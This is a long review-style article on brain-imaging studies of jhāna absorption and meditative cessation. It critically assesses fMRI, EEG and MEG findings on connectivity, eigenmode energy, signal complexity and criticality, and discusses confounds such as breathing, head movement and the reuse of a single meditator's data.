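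Ganesan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, checked how consistent the regional scores were across the 27 runs. For each of 50 networks or groups of regions, they calculated reliability as the share of variation that came from stable differences between regions rather than from changes between runs. If differences between regions account for 9 units of variance and changes between runs for 1, the reliability is 0.9. Six of the 50 reached the team's threshold for good reliability in every jhāna, and 13 did after the team corrected for the meditator's ratings of his attention and of each jhāna's intensity.

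This shows that the scanner could measure his brain consistently and that the ratings carried some information. But the team analysed only the jhāna runs, so we can't tell whether he reproduced a pattern specific to jhāna. Brain regions differ in stable ways whatever a person is doing, so counting backwards might have produced equally reliable scores.

### Recurring patterns of connectivity

In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same runs to study functional connectivity, the correlation between the signals of different brain regions. They calculated the correlations among 49 regions and networks within a 46.4-second window, then moved the window along and repeated the calculation. A clustering program then sorted the results into recurring patterns, or "brain states".

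The program found five patterns. The team discarded two because they looked like noise and occurred only in the last run. That run contained no other patterns, so 26 runs and three patterns remained.

| Pattern | Share of time in jhāna | Share of time in control tasks | Change in deeper jhānas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode network opposed to other regions | 31% | 19% | More common |
| Hyperconnected | 27% | 16% | Less common |
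| Sparsely connected | 42% | 65% | No significant change |

The default mode network is a set of brain areas most active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. In the first pattern, the signal from the network's left medial prefrontal area tended to fall when signals elsewhere rose. Treves and colleagues connect this with the suppression of verbal thought, which would fit descriptions of jhāna. However, the pattern was no more common when the meditator reported less inner narration.

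In the hyperconnected pattern, signals across most of the cortex rose and fell together with those of the thalamus and the reward areas, and the somatomotor networks had particularly strong connections. Treves and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects awareness of the body and the senses. It became rarer as the jhānas deepened, and in the formless jhānas its episodes lasted longer in runs where the meditator reported stronger physical sensations (r = 0.60). It was also less common in runs where his attention was wider (r = −0.43). The team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested, so the second in particular could be due to chance.

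Hyperconnectivity is therefore not a sign of deep absorption in this meditator. It was most common early on, when the body is still prominent.

His brain also switched between patterns slightly more often in jhāna (5% of images) than during the tasks (4%). Treves and colleagues point out that anaesthesia usually reduces such switching, so in this respect jhāna does not resemble unconsciousness.

The timing is imprecise because the fifth jhāna lasted only about as long as one window, so most windows covering it must also have included part of a neighbouring jhāna. The comparison with the control tasks is also less certain than it looks. The team tested the jhāna runs against the average of the four control runs as if that average were exact, but four runs by one person give only a rough estimate.

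Chowdhury and colleagues combined fMRI with EEG in a practitioner who had meditated for more than 23,000 hours. In the fMRI data, the brain's networks were less separate in jhāna than in the control tasks, and connectivity across the whole brain was higher. The default mode and visual networks in particular became less distinct from the rest. Some of these results depended on the choice of control task.

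The EEG results were the same for every task. Power fell across a broad range of frequencies and Lempel-Ziv complexity rose, the opposite of propofol's effects.

Lempel-Ziv complexity stays the same if the whole signal shrinks by the same proportion throughout. It can rise if slow waves shrink more than fast activity does, or if the brain's signal weakens while electrical noise stays the same. The increase may therefore show that brain activity became more varied, but it may partly result from the fall in power.

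A second EEG study of one meditator, *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025), compared rhythmic and non-rhythmic connectivity across 29 sessions. The rhythmic kind relied on steady phase differences, much like the synchrony measure in the 2004 gamma study. One way to measure non-rhythmic connectivity is to turn short stretches of EEG into symbols according to their shape, then test whether the symbols at one site help predict those at another.

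The non-rhythmic measures distinguished the jhānas better than the rhythmic ones across several frequency ranges. If that holds for other people, a search for synchronized rhythms could miss much of what changes in jhāna. In the deeper jhānas, the influence of sensory areas on higher ones ("feedforward") also became closer in strength to the influence of higher areas on sensory ones ("feedback").

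### Eigenmodes and the formula for energy

Regional scores and correlations describe the brain piece by piece. Eigenmode decomposition describes activity across the whole cortex at once.

The folded surface of the cortex has a set of basic patterns, or eigenmodes, much as a guitar string does. The string can vibrate as one long arc, as two halves, as three thirds and so on, and any shape it takes is a mixture of these. In the coarsest of the cortical patterns, activity is high over one large part of the cortex and low over another. In finer ones, high and low patches alternate over shorter distances. *Beyond networks functional connectivity as eigenmode resonance* explains that researchers can derive such patterns from recorded activity or from the brain's structure. The Harvard group uses "geometric" eigenmodes, which depend only on the shape of the cortex.

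The calculation starts with an average cortical surface from many people. Solving an equation for this surface gives the patterns, ψ₁ to ψ₂₀₀, and a number for each, its eigenvalue λ, which is larger for finer patterns. For every fMRI image, the researchers then find the weights that best reproduce the activity at each point x on the cortex at time t:

activity(x, t) ≈ w₁(t)ψ₁(x) + w₂(t)ψ₂(x) + … + w₂₀₀(t)ψ₂₀₀(x)

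Weights can be positive or negative, because a pattern can appear with its high and low patches swapped. Two further quantities follow for each mode k:

power = |wₖ(t)|

energy = |wₖ(t)|² × λₖ²

Power here is the size of the weight. Unlike EEG power, it isn't squared, so doubling the size of a signal only doubles its power.

Finer patterns have much more energy. For a simple wave of wavelength L, the eigenvalue λ is (2π/L)². Energy scales with λ², so halving the wavelength at the same weight makes λ four times as large and the energy sixteen times as large. A change that is the same everywhere on the cortex has an eigenvalue of zero and therefore no energy, however large the change is.

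Suppose that activity consists of only two modes, and that the fine one has half the wavelength of the coarse one.

| | Coarse mode | Fine mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1 | 4 | |
| Weight | 6 | 2 | |
| Power | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Energy | 6² × 1² = 36 | 2² × 4² = 64 | 100 |

The fine mode has a third of the coarse mode's power but almost twice the energy. If both weights change to 3, total power falls from 8 to 6, while total energy rises from 100 to 153. Energy can therefore rise even when the overall strength of activity falls.

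The fineness factor λ² doesn't always affect comparisons between meditation and a control task. The group reports its averages on a logarithmic scale, which turns the factor into a constant added to each mode's value. Because each mode's constant is the same in both conditions, it cancels when researchers compare the same mode across conditions or compare averages of many modes' logarithms. It affects the result only if they sum the energies before taking the logarithm.

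The group first applied this method to jhāna in a single, intensively scanned meditator. Both power and energy were higher in some jhānas than in the control tasks. Activity in modes of intermediate fineness switched between rising and falling more than once as the jhānas deepened. The differences were related to his ratings of attention, sensations and the intensity of each jhāna.

### The study of 20 meditators

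In the group's larger study, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) tested whether these findings apply to more people. They scanned 20 experienced meditators aged 26 to 67, who averaged about 20,500 hours of practice, though this varied widely. Eighteen practised the intermediate grade of jhāna and two the deep grade. To prepare, the participants meditated lying down while listening to recorded scanner noise.

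A full pass through the eight jhānas took 34 minutes on average, about four times as long as in the 2023 case study. The control tasks were nearly the same as in that study, except that participants recalled the past week instead of the past two weeks. Some participants reported mild jhāna qualities during these tasks too.

#### Regional activity

The group showed the same shift from the front of the brain to the back as the single meditator. Across the eight jhānas, regional homogeneity fell in prefrontal areas and rose in visual, parietal and somatomotor areas. It also fell in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem area involved in arousal, as it had in the single case. However, orbitofrontal scores rose across the series in the single meditator but fell in the group, which further weakens the case for linking them to pleasure.

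The team also compared its brain maps with maps built from many earlier experiments on 123 psychological topics. The jhāna maps resembled those for attention, planning and action, and were unlike those for emotion, stress and autobiographical memory. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the meditators were planning, because one brain area takes part in many activities. Planning is also an odd match for states in which deliberate thought falls away.

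#### The flattened hierarchy

In ordinary waking, the cortex has a rough hierarchy. At one end are areas devoted to a single sense or to movement, and at the other are areas that combine many kinds of information, such as those in the default mode network. To measure this hierarchy, the team correlated the signals of 400 cortical regions, kept the strongest tenth of the correlations and compared the regions' patterns of connections. An algorithm then placed the regions along a line, called the principal gradient, so that regions with similar patterns were close together.

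The two ends of the gradient were clearly separate during the control tasks and much closer together in jhāna. Gradient values rose in visual and right temporal areas and fell at the tip of the left temporal lobe. The analysis found a difference between jhāna in general and the control tasks but no significant trend from the first jhāna to the eighth, although the team describes the change as a progressive collapse of the hierarchy.

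Some of the flattening could come from having less data for the jhānas. The average jhāna lasted about four minutes, while the control tasks lasted eight. Shorter recordings give noisier correlations, which can blur the differences between regions.

#### Eigenmode power and energy

The eigenmode result reversed, with lower average power in all eight jhānas than in the control tasks. Average energy was also significantly lower in all but the first and second jhānas. Both measures fell from the first jhāna to the fifth and then partly recovered. The differences from the control tasks were most marked in the fifth and sixth jhānas, but the text gives no percentages for them.

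Finer patterns could explain why energy did not clearly fall in the first two jhānas, as in the example with two modes. But the team found no significant difference in how the jhānas affected coarse and fine modes. Brief, strong fluctuations could also be the cause, because squaring the weights makes these fluctuations affect energy more than power.

Yang and colleagues call the conflict with their earlier single-case study surprising and suggest that the meditator in that study may have been unusual. They also note that studies of LSD and DMT, which found increased activity in these patterns, used up to 10,000 modes based on the brain's wiring. A study of 200 geometric modes might therefore miss increases in very fine patterns. This might explain the difference from the drug studies, but it does not explain the difference from the single case well, because that study also used geometric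 modes.

### High energy by one measure, low by another

The practitioner whom Chowdhury and colleagues studied had lower EEG power in jhāna than in the control tasks, while the single meditator in the first eigenmode study, probably the same person, had higher eigenmode energy. The two results are compatible because the measures have little in common. EEG power comes from fast changes in voltage, whereas the eigenmode analysis used changes in blood oxygen that take 10 to 100 seconds and gave extra weight to fine spatial detail.

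The phrase "high-energy state" therefore means little unless the measure is stated. Measured by eigenmode energy, jhāna was a high-energy state in one person and mostly a low-energy state in a group of 20. Using EEG power, Chowdhury and colleagues found a low-energy state, while Dennison found a very high-energy one, with waves of hundreds of microvolts. None of these studies measured how much fuel the brain used.

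The felt energy of pīti is also distinct from the measured eigenmode energy. In the group study, people who reported more bliss and joy in the first two jhānas did not have significantly higher or lower eigenmode energy. With 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but it provides no evidence of one.

### How many people the papers describe

The number of papers gives a misleading impression of the number of people scanned.

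| Source | Practitioner | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, case study | Aged 51, about 23,110 hours | 27 fMRI runs |
| Treves and colleagues | Aged 52, at least 20,000 hours | 27 fMRI runs |
| Ganesan and colleagues | Aged 51, about 23,000 hours | 27 fMRI runs |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Over 23,000 hours | fMRI and EEG |
| *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* | Over 20,000 hours | 29 EEG sessions |
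| *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* | Over 6,000 hours | fMRI and EEG |
| Yang and colleagues, group study | 20 people, about 20,500 hours on average | 22 fMRI runs |

Ganesan and colleagues state that they reused the 2023 recordings. Treves and colleagues also reused them, as shown by the identical average run length of 512.01 seconds, although the meditator's stated age differs by one year. Agreement among these three papers is therefore not replication. A head movement or unusual breathing habit that affected the recordings could have affected all three analyses.

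The same man is probably also the subject of the fMRI and EEG study, the EEG connectivity study and the first eigenmode study. This is an inference from the similar amount of practice and the shared research group.

He may also be one of the 20. One participant in the group study did not mark the transitions to the seventh and eighth jhānas because doing so would have disturbed the practice, and he also left them unmarked in 2023. The group study's main comparisons covered only regions that had stood out in the earlier case studies. This makes small effects easier to detect, but those comparisons could miss a region that changes in most people and not in him. The team reports whole-brain analyses separately.

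The studies in the table cover 21 people if he was also among the 20, and 22 if he was not. This assumes that he is the subject of all the group's single-person papers and that the meditator scanned by Hagerty and colleagues did not take part in the later research.

Scanning one person many times is useful because few people can enter the jhānas on demand in a noisy scanner, and repeated runs let researchers link changes in a person's brain to changes in their reports. But measuring one man's height 27 times doesn't reveal the average height of men, and the significance tests in the case studies likewise show only what would probably happen if the same man meditated again. The reversal of the eigenmode result shows how wrong a generalization from him could be.

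The results varied even within this one meditator. Over the five days, his runs became longer, the hyperconnected pattern became rarer and the sparsely connected one became more common. Treves and colleagues also found that his runs fell into two groups. In 11 runs, the pattern in which the default mode network opposes other regions became more common as he moved through the jhānas, while in the other 15 it stayed rare.

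### Breathing, head movement and control tasks

Breathing could produce some of the fMRI results, because it changes blood oxygen throughout the brain. Suppose two regions have unrelated signals, each with variance 1, and breathing adds the same fluctuation to both, also with variance 1. The correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.5, although the regions are still not communicating. The same thing would happen between most pairs of regions, which would look like hyperconnectivity.

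The teams measured breathing with a chest belt and pulse with a sensor, then removed the signal changes that breathing and pulse would be expected to cause. In the 2023 case study, this included the effects of gradual changes in breathing volume. The correction is useful but imperfect, especially if breathing changes at the same moments as the meditative state, because a statistical model then cannot separate their effects on the signal. This is a realistic concern because Mago and colleagues found slower breathing in jhāna.

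The case study also compared breathing between conditions and found a significant difference between the first jhāna and counting, but not between counting and the fourth or fifth jhāna. The team found no steady rise or fall in breathing from the first jhāna to the last. But they tested only for a straight-line trend, and many of the brain changes followed curves. The test could have missed breathing that slowed until the middle of the series and then recovered.

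Head movement tends to raise regional homogeneity by making neighbouring cubes change together. Yang and colleagues removed images with too much movement in both their case study and their group study. Treves and colleagues kept such images because removing them can disrupt a moving-window analysis, and reduced sudden jumps in the signal instead. Ganesan and colleagues found that correcting for average movement made little difference to reliability. Movement therefore probably doesn't explain the consistency between runs, but the meditator may still have moved less in jhāna than while counting silently.

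The results depend on the control task. When the case study compared the first jhāna with both runs of counting, parts of the prefrontal cortex had higher regional homogeneity in jhāna. When it used only the second run, during which the participant had not reported meditating, prefrontal scores were lower in jhāna. Both control tasks require effort and silent speech, so anyone who lies still and stops calculating, or who becomes drowsy, might show less prefrontal activity than during mental arithmetic. The group study did not record EEG in the scanner, which could have helped to rule out drowsiness.

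The trends across the jhānas avoid this problem because they compare one jhāna with another. But the jhānas always came in the same order, so depth of absorption increased along with time in the scanner. A person may breathe more slowly, move less or grow sleepier over half an hour whatever their state of mind. Researchers could separate the effects of depth and time by asking the same meditators to stay in the second jhāna for the whole half-hour. If the shift from front to back still appeared, it would be due to time rather than depth.

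## Signal complexity and criticality during deep absorption

The fMRI studies used silent recall and mental arithmetic as control tasks, whereas Mago and colleagues compared jhāna with another form of meditation. They conclude that absorption moves the brain closer to criticality. Their EEG recordings show a more varied signal in jhāna, but the evidence that this is a shift towards criticality is much weaker.

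### Jhāna compared with mindfulness of breathing

The participants were ten lay practitioners aged 45 to 76, with 2,260 to 32,173 hours of practice. Shaila Catherine, a co-author of the paper, led them through a ten-day silent retreat in the style of the Burmese teacher Pa-Auk Sayadaw. In this style, an inner light or image replaces the breath as the object of absorption. The comparison practice was mindfulness of breathing, which keeps attention on the changing sensations of the breath and does not lead to absorption.

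The team gave participants six days to settle and recorded them on the last four. Each session began with 25 minutes of silent meditation. In the jhāna sessions, participants went through the four form jhānas and pressed a button at each transition.

The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation. An effect of 0.5 means the average in jhāna was half a standard deviation higher than in mindfulness.

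| Measure | Jhāna compared with mindfulness | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fading of the senses | +0.41 | 0.014 |
| Breathing rate | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | +0.53 | 0.004 |
| Sample entropy | +0.61 | <0.001 |
| Permutation entropy | +0.63 | <0.001 |
| Hjorth mobility | +0.61 | 0.001 |
| Flatness of the power spectrum | +0.57 | <0.001 |
| Alpha power | −0.27 | <0.001 |
| Gamma power | +0.65 | <0.001 |
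| Largest Lyapunov exponent | −0.63 | <0.001 |

Sample entropy measures how hard it is to predict the signal's next value from the last two. Permutation entropy measures how evenly the six possible orderings of three values, such as low–high–middle, occur in the signal. Hjorth mobility measures how fast the signal changes relative to its size.

These measures overlap a lot because they all tend to rise when a signal contains more fast activity and less slow activity. For example, the mobility of a pure 20 Hz wave is twice that of a 10 Hz wave. Gamma rose and alpha fell in jhāna, so the diversity measures probably all reflect much the same change.

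The p values are also probably too small. The team did not correct them for the number of measures. Its statistical model assumed that jhāna changed everyone by the same amount, but Lempel-Ziv complexity varied more between participants in jhāna than in mindfulness.

### The argument for a shift towards criticality

Mago and colleagues argue that noise does not explain the more diverse signal in jhāna, because chaoticity fell while diversity rose. The largest Lyapunov exponent was above zero in both practices but closer to zero in jhāna, which would put the brain nearer to the edge of chaos. Propofol and xenon have the opposite effect.

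But the two findings are not independent. Lempel-Ziv complexity and the Lyapunov exponent were correlated at −0.95, so either one accounts for about 90% of the variance in the other.

The estimation method may partly explain the lower exponent. The algorithm fits a line to the growing distance between pairs of similar moments. In a smooth signal, this distance grows gradually, but in a jagged signal it jumps almost at once and then levels off, which makes the fitted line flatter. Extra fast activity could therefore lower the estimated exponent even if the brain's dynamics were no more stable.

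Researchers could check this by scrambling the timing of each recording's waves while keeping the power at every frequency the same. If the scrambled recordings still differed between jhāna and mindfulness, the power spectrum alone would explain the result.

Long-range correlations should be stronger near a critical point. In jhāna, they were weaker in the theta, alpha and beta bands (by 0.23, 0.22 and 0.41 standard deviations) and stronger only in low gamma (by 0.15). Mago and colleagues call this a "frequency-specific reorganization", but three of the four significant changes go against their conclusion that jhāna brings the brain closer to a critical point.

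Muscle activity may also have affected the results. The team removed noisy stretches by eye and did not separate the EEG into components, because participants sat still and few artifacts were visible. Weak muscle tension is easy to miss this way. A slight smile during pīti could raise gamma, flatten the spectrum and increase Lempel-Ziv complexity. It would not explain the fall in alpha, though. That fall can also increase complexity, because alpha is a regular rhythm.

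Slower breathing could have reduced alpha if it raised carbon dioxide, but then it should have reduced low gamma too. Neither breathing nor muscle activity easily explains the whole pattern, although the two together might.

The recordings do not test for Dennison's infraslow waves, because the team filtered out frequencies below 0.5 Hz before calculating complexity. Delta power did not differ significantly between the practices.

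### Sensory fading and a stronger response to odd sounds

After each silent session, participants kept meditating for 12 minutes while listening to vowels. The vowels came in groups of five and usually alternated, as in A-O-A-O-A. In 20% of the groups, the last vowel repeated the one before it, as in A-O-A-O-O. An unexpected sound normally makes the EEG at the front and centre of the head more negative within about a quarter of a second, even if the person isn't paying attention. Researchers call this difference the mismatch negativity.

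In many such experiments, the odd sound also differs physically from the one before it, so it may cause a larger response only because it activates neurons that have not just been active. Here, the odd vowel repeated the one before it, so neural fatigue should have made the response smaller. A larger response is therefore better evidence that the brain detected a break in the pattern.

Mago and colleagues expected jhāna to weaken this response because participants reported that their senses faded. Their preregistered test, at a single electrode, found no significant difference (p = 0.24). When they averaged four electrodes around the peak of the response, it was stronger in jhāna (p = 0.037). A test that allowed for the many time points gave p = 0.0494. Averaging several electrodes is reasonable, but this result needs replication because it is marginal and appeared only after the planned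 test had failed.

If the effect is real, it doesn't contradict participants' reports of fading. The brain can detect an odd sound early and automatically, but noticing it may depend on later processing that absorption reduces. Participants described the fading only after the session, so their reports don't show whether they heard any particular vowel.

The stronger response is also ambiguous evidence for criticality. A system near a critical point should react strongly to disturbances. But Mago and colleagues note that psychedelics generally weaken the mismatch negativity, even though other evidence suggests they move the brain towards criticality. Ketamine also weakens this response, in people who may be having vivid experiences. The size of the response is therefore a poor guide to criticality or consciousness.

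Laukkonen (2026), in *Clear Mind*, offers another explanation, in which meditation improves the brain's signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the part of a brain response that changes with what is happening in the world, and the noise is the variation that remains when the event is the same:

total variance = variance between the average responses to different events + average variance within each event

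Suppose the average response is 6 microvolts when there is a tone and 2 when there is not. If both are equally common, the signal variance is 4. With a noise variance of 16, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25. If meditation halves the noise variance, the ratio doubles to 0.5, although the response to the tone hasn't changed.

Laukkonen describes a test of this idea by Nath and colleagues in 29 experienced Vipassana practitioners, who meditated while tones played and periodically reported how deep their meditation was. In deep meditation, the response to the ordinary tones was more consistent and stood out more clearly from background activity. A computer program also detected more accurately whether a tone had played, but it was no better at identifying which kind.

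This makes it more plausible that the brain keeps responding to sound while the senses seem to fade. A fall in alpha could make background activity both weaker and more varied, which would explain how the signal-to-noise ratio and complexity could rise together. But less noise would not by itself enlarge the mismatch negativity, because averaging over many sounds already removes most unrelated activity. A quieter background would make the average more precise, but a larger average would require a change in the signal itself.

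The evidence that meditation affects the mismatch negativity is mixed. Laukkonen cites a larger study by Fucci and colleagues that found no effect from two other kinds of meditation. He also co-authored both the jhāna study and the test in Vipassana practitioners, so neither is independent support for his theory.

### Whether chaoticity should rise or fall

The claim that jhāna is both less chaotic and closer to criticality led to a dispute on the online forum LessWrong. In *Critical Meditation Theory*, a writer using the name lsusr placed brain activity on a single line from order to disorder, with the critical point in between. Lsusr put the resting brain slightly on the ordered, or subcritical, side and cited the finding that jhāna reduces chaoticity and brings the brain closer to criticality.

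A commenter pointed out that these claims conflict. If the brain starts on the ordered side, it has to become more disordered to reach the critical point, so its chaoticity should rise.

lsusr replied that there are two variables: gain, which is how strongly the system amplifies a disturbance, and noise. An old bomb might explode because its fuse is sensitive or because the room is shaking. On this account, jhāna raises gain and lowers noise. The commenter objected that the two of them had just agreed to treat gain as roughly the Lyapunov exponent, which fell in jhāna. lsusr then conceded that, by the logic of the post, deep concentration should move the brain away from criticality and only insight should move it closer. In the revised version, the gain in jhāna is unknown.

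The commenter was right about the post, but the objection does not refute Mago and colleagues, because they start from the chaotic side of the edge of chaos, where moving towards the boundary means becoming less chaotic. The anaesthesia study by Maschke and colleagues also placed the waking brain on the chaotic side, but the branching ratio, which measures whether activity spreads or dies out, suggested a slightly different kind of change.

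A brain can be subcritical by one measure and chaotic by another. Suppose that at rest each burst of activity triggers 0.95 further bursts on average and the Lyapunov exponent is 0.2. If these values changed to 0.98 and 0.1, the brain would be closer to both critical boundaries, which are 1 for the number of bursts and 0 for the exponent. Activity would spread more easily, and similar states would move apart more slowly.

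Gain and the Lyapunov exponent are therefore not interchangeable. A positive exponent isn't enough for chaos, because a quantity that doubles at every step has one but only grows. Kanders and colleagues, whom Mago and colleagues cite, showed in 2017 that the two kinds of criticality need not occur together in neural networks.

This makes the jhāna result coherent without showing that it is true. The argument depends on the brain being on the chaotic side, which is hard to confirm because the exponent is difficult to estimate from noisy EEG. Mago and colleagues mention avalanches and the 0–1 chaos test as alternatives for future work. Until someone applies them to jhāna, the evidence concerns only the edge of chaos.

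### Buddhist monks in a MEG scanner

Pascarella and colleagues measured avalanches in Theravada monks in a study published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*. The study provides good evidence that concentration and insight meditation both differ from rest, but little evidence that they differ from each other. However, Petrova (2026), in *Brain scans of Buddhist monks reveal how different meditation styles alter consciousness*, reported for the news site PsyPost that the two styles change the brain in distinct ways.

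The monks came from the Santacittarama monastery in Italy and had practised for 15,343 hours on average. They alternated three minutes of rest with six minutes of one of the two practices, without controlling their breath. They focused on a single object in the concentration blocks, but the study did not establish whether anyone entered jhāna.

In the ten monks analyzed, Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher during both practices than at rest, mainly in parietal areas. Long-range correlations fell across much of the cortex, in the gamma band and in the signal as a whole.

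The team then trained a computer program on 18 measures from each of 158 brain regions and tested it on monks whose recordings were not used in training. The last column gives the probability that the program would score a random recording from the first condition as more typical of that condition than a random recording from the second.

| Comparison | Correct classifications | Probability of correct ranking |
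|---|---|---|
| Concentration and rest | 76.5% | 90% |
| Insight and rest | 73.1% | 87% |
| Concentration and insight | 48.1% | 49% |

The program could recognise meditation, mostly from the weaker long-range correlations, but it could only guess which kind of meditation it was.

Avalanches provided the only sign of a difference. In a critical system, large and long avalanches become rarer according to two power laws with exponents τ for size and α for duration. These exponents also predict how average size grows with duration:

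predicted growth exponent = (α − 1) / (τ − 1)

If τ is 1.5 and α is 2, the predicted growth exponent is 2, so an avalanche that lasts twice as long should be four times as large. If the measured exponent is 1.7, the deviation from criticality is 0.3. Comparing the predicted and measured exponents is a stricter test than looking for a single power law, which can appear without criticality.

The deviation was smaller in insight meditation than at rest or in concentration, which suggests a shift towards criticality. Concentration showed no such shift. But none of these regional differences remained significant after correction for the number of regions tested.

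During concentration, monks with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity were also further from avalanche criticality (r = 0.92). If the pattern is real, it is hard to reconcile with the theory that absorption brings the brain closer to criticality, since concentration is the practice that leads to jhāna. Higher complexity is therefore not a reliable sign that the brain is approaching every kind of critical point.

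D'Andrea, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Mindfulness meditation styles differently modulate source-level MEG microstate dynamics and complexity*, analysed the same recordings as a sequence of brief, recurring patterns of brain activity. The sequence was more complex during concentration than at rest, and more complex still during insight. This supports the first analysis but doesn't replicate it, because both used the same monks' recordings.

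### Why studies of complexity disagree

Atad, Mediano and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider literature in *Meditation and complexity* and found that complexity tends to rise during meditation, but there are clear exceptions. In *Contrasting Electroencephalography-Derived Entropy and Neural Oscillations With Highly Skilled Meditators*, Young, Arterberry and Martin (2021) found lower entropy in meditation than in mind-wandering. They also cite a study in which complexity fell during Sahaja Yoga, a practice that aims at a mind without thoughts.

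Practice type does not explain the conflicting results well, although a mind with fewer thoughts might be expected to produce a simpler signal. The review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes a study by Walter and Hinterberger of 30 meditators with about 20 years of practice. Their complexity was higher than at rest both when they focused their attention and when they entered "thoughtless emptiness". Pascarella and colleagues report that Atad and colleagues also found no consistent difference between meditation styles.

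The comparison condition could matter more. Meditation could look simple compared with mind-wandering, which may move through many memories and plans, but complex compared with rest, when a person may do very little. However, Pascarella and colleagues cite a study by Lu and Rodriguez-Larios that found higher complexity during breath focus than during mind-wandering in people who had never meditated before. The effect may therefore depend on expertise as well as on the comparison.

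| Study | Comparison | Complexity in meditation | Long-range correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mago and colleagues | Jhāna and mindfulness | Higher | Weaker in three bands, stronger in one |
| Pascarella and colleagues | Two practices and rest | Higher | Weaker |
| Walter and Hinterberger | Three practices and rest | Higher in two | Weaker |
| Lu and Rodriguez-Larios | Breath focus and mind-wandering, beginners | Higher | — |
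| Young, Arterberry and Martin | Meditation and mind-wandering, experts | Lower | — |

Young and colleagues calculated entropy across all frequencies together and suggest that this is why their results differ from those of a study that found increases within separate bands. A calculation across all frequencies is sensitive to the balance between slow and fast activity, and so to muscle tension, which adds fast activity to the scalp signal. If people relaxed their faces more in meditation than while mind-wandering, the signal's entropy could fall without any change in the brain.

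Researchers also disagree about what weaker long-range correlations mean. Walter and Hinterberger interpreted them as a move deeper into the subcritical range. Pascarella and colleagues found them alongside higher complexity and a flatter spectrum, and suggested that the brain may have become more excitable and closer to criticality. Whether a state counts as "closer to criticality" therefore depends on the choice of measure as much as whether it counts as "high-energy" does.

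Long practice creates a different problem because it may change the resting brain. Atad and colleagues found that baseline complexity falls with proficiency. *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* (Oswald, Zarka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result using a measure of the direction of influence between brain areas. The measure compares how well activity in area A matches later activity in area B with how well activity in B matches later activity in A. If the two are equal, the recording looks the same when played backwards. A difference suggests that one area leads.

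Oswald and colleagues tracked this difference over time in resting EEG from 96 people, 68 of whom practised Isha Yoga. Its average size did not vary with experience, but it stayed within a narrower range in people with more hours of practice (a correlation of −0.33 at one of the main timescales). The people who practise most may have differed from the start. In 28 healthy adults who took an eight-week mindfulness course, the range narrowed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

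If experts' brain activity is less varied at rest, a rise in complexity during meditation might partly reflect an unusually low starting point. The monks do not clearly fit this explanation, since the most experienced tended to show smaller differences between meditation and rest. Mago and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two practices in the same people. Their results suggest that jhāna may be closer to criticality than mindfulness of breathing, but they did not compare either practice with rest, so they cannot show whether jhāna is closer than ordinary waking.

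## Reported absence of consciousness: brief and extended cessation

A varied EEG fits most theories of consciousness when it occurs in jhāna, which meditators remember as vivid, but it would be harder to explain in cessation, when they report experiencing nothing. In recordings, neither brief nor extended cessation looks much like deep sleep or anaesthesia. But most research on brief cessation leaves out the cessation itself, and it is unclear whether experience stopped during the extended kind.

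### Thirty-seven brief cessations in one man

Most of what researchers know about the EEG of brief cessation comes from one meditator. Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues recorded him, a 51-year-old meditation teacher, between November 2019 and March 2020 for *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation “cessation” experiences using EEG spectral analysis* (2023). He is a co-author of the paper and has helped fund the research programme behind it. His estimated 23,110 hours of practice is the same figure given for the man in the 27 fMRI runs, so much of the evidence on jhāna and on cessation may come from the same person.

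He meditated with his eyes closed in 29 sessions of 7 to 61 minutes. In 16 of them he practised insight meditation and inclined towards cessation. In the other 13 he practised fire kasina, which uses the images that appear behind closed eyelids.

Each of this man's cessations came with an involuntary eye flutter and a large blink, which seem to mark the moment when awareness stops. He and a colleague searched the recordings independently and found the blinks at the same points. The team does not know why they occur, and other meditators describe body twitches instead.

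After each session, he graded his cessations by how clear the lead-up, entrance, gap, exit and after-effects had been. He gave 46 of the 69 cessations the top grade. The team kept 37 of these, each at least 80 seconds from any other cessation and 40 seconds from either end of the session. For comparison, they marked 27 random moments in the same sessions, each at least 160 seconds from any cessation.

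In one session with seven cessations, the meditator also pressed a button after each one. The median delay from blink to press was 3.6 seconds (range 2.1 to 7.2). If the blink marks the start, the cessations were short, but the delay also includes the time he needed to notice his return and press the button. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*, a second paper on the same events, states that the study did not measure how long a cessation lasts.

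The blink also obscures the EEG signal, so the team discarded about three seconds on either side of it. If the gaps were as short as the button presses suggest, the remaining data contain very little of any cessation. They mostly cover the periods before and after the gaps, when the meditator was, by his own account, conscious.

### Alpha power and connectivity around the gap

Chowdhury and colleagues divided the remaining data into four periods of about 18 seconds and compared each with the control moments. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

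| Time relative to the blink | Alpha power | Theta power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 21.5 seconds before | Lower at the back of the head (0.95) | — |
| 21.5 to 3 seconds before | Lower over a wider area | Higher, mainly at the right and back (0.57) |
| 3 to 21.5 seconds after | Lowest, across the whole head (3.79) | Lower at the centre (1.05) |
| 21.5 to 40 seconds after | Partly recovered (0.96) | — |

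The paper describes alpha power as starting to fall about 40 seconds before a cessation, but its analysis begins at that point. Alpha power was already low in the first period, so the fall may have started earlier. Delta and beta power did not change significantly.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that alpha also weakens in disorders of consciousness, and they suggest that cessation may be closer to unconsciousness than other meditative states are. But delta strengthens in those patients, and it did not in the meditator. Alpha was also weakest just after the cessation, when the meditator was awake and felt unusually clear, and the team reads this as a possible sign of renewed wakefulness. Weak alpha can't be evidence of unconsciousness before the cessation and of alertness after it without other evidence to distinguish the two.

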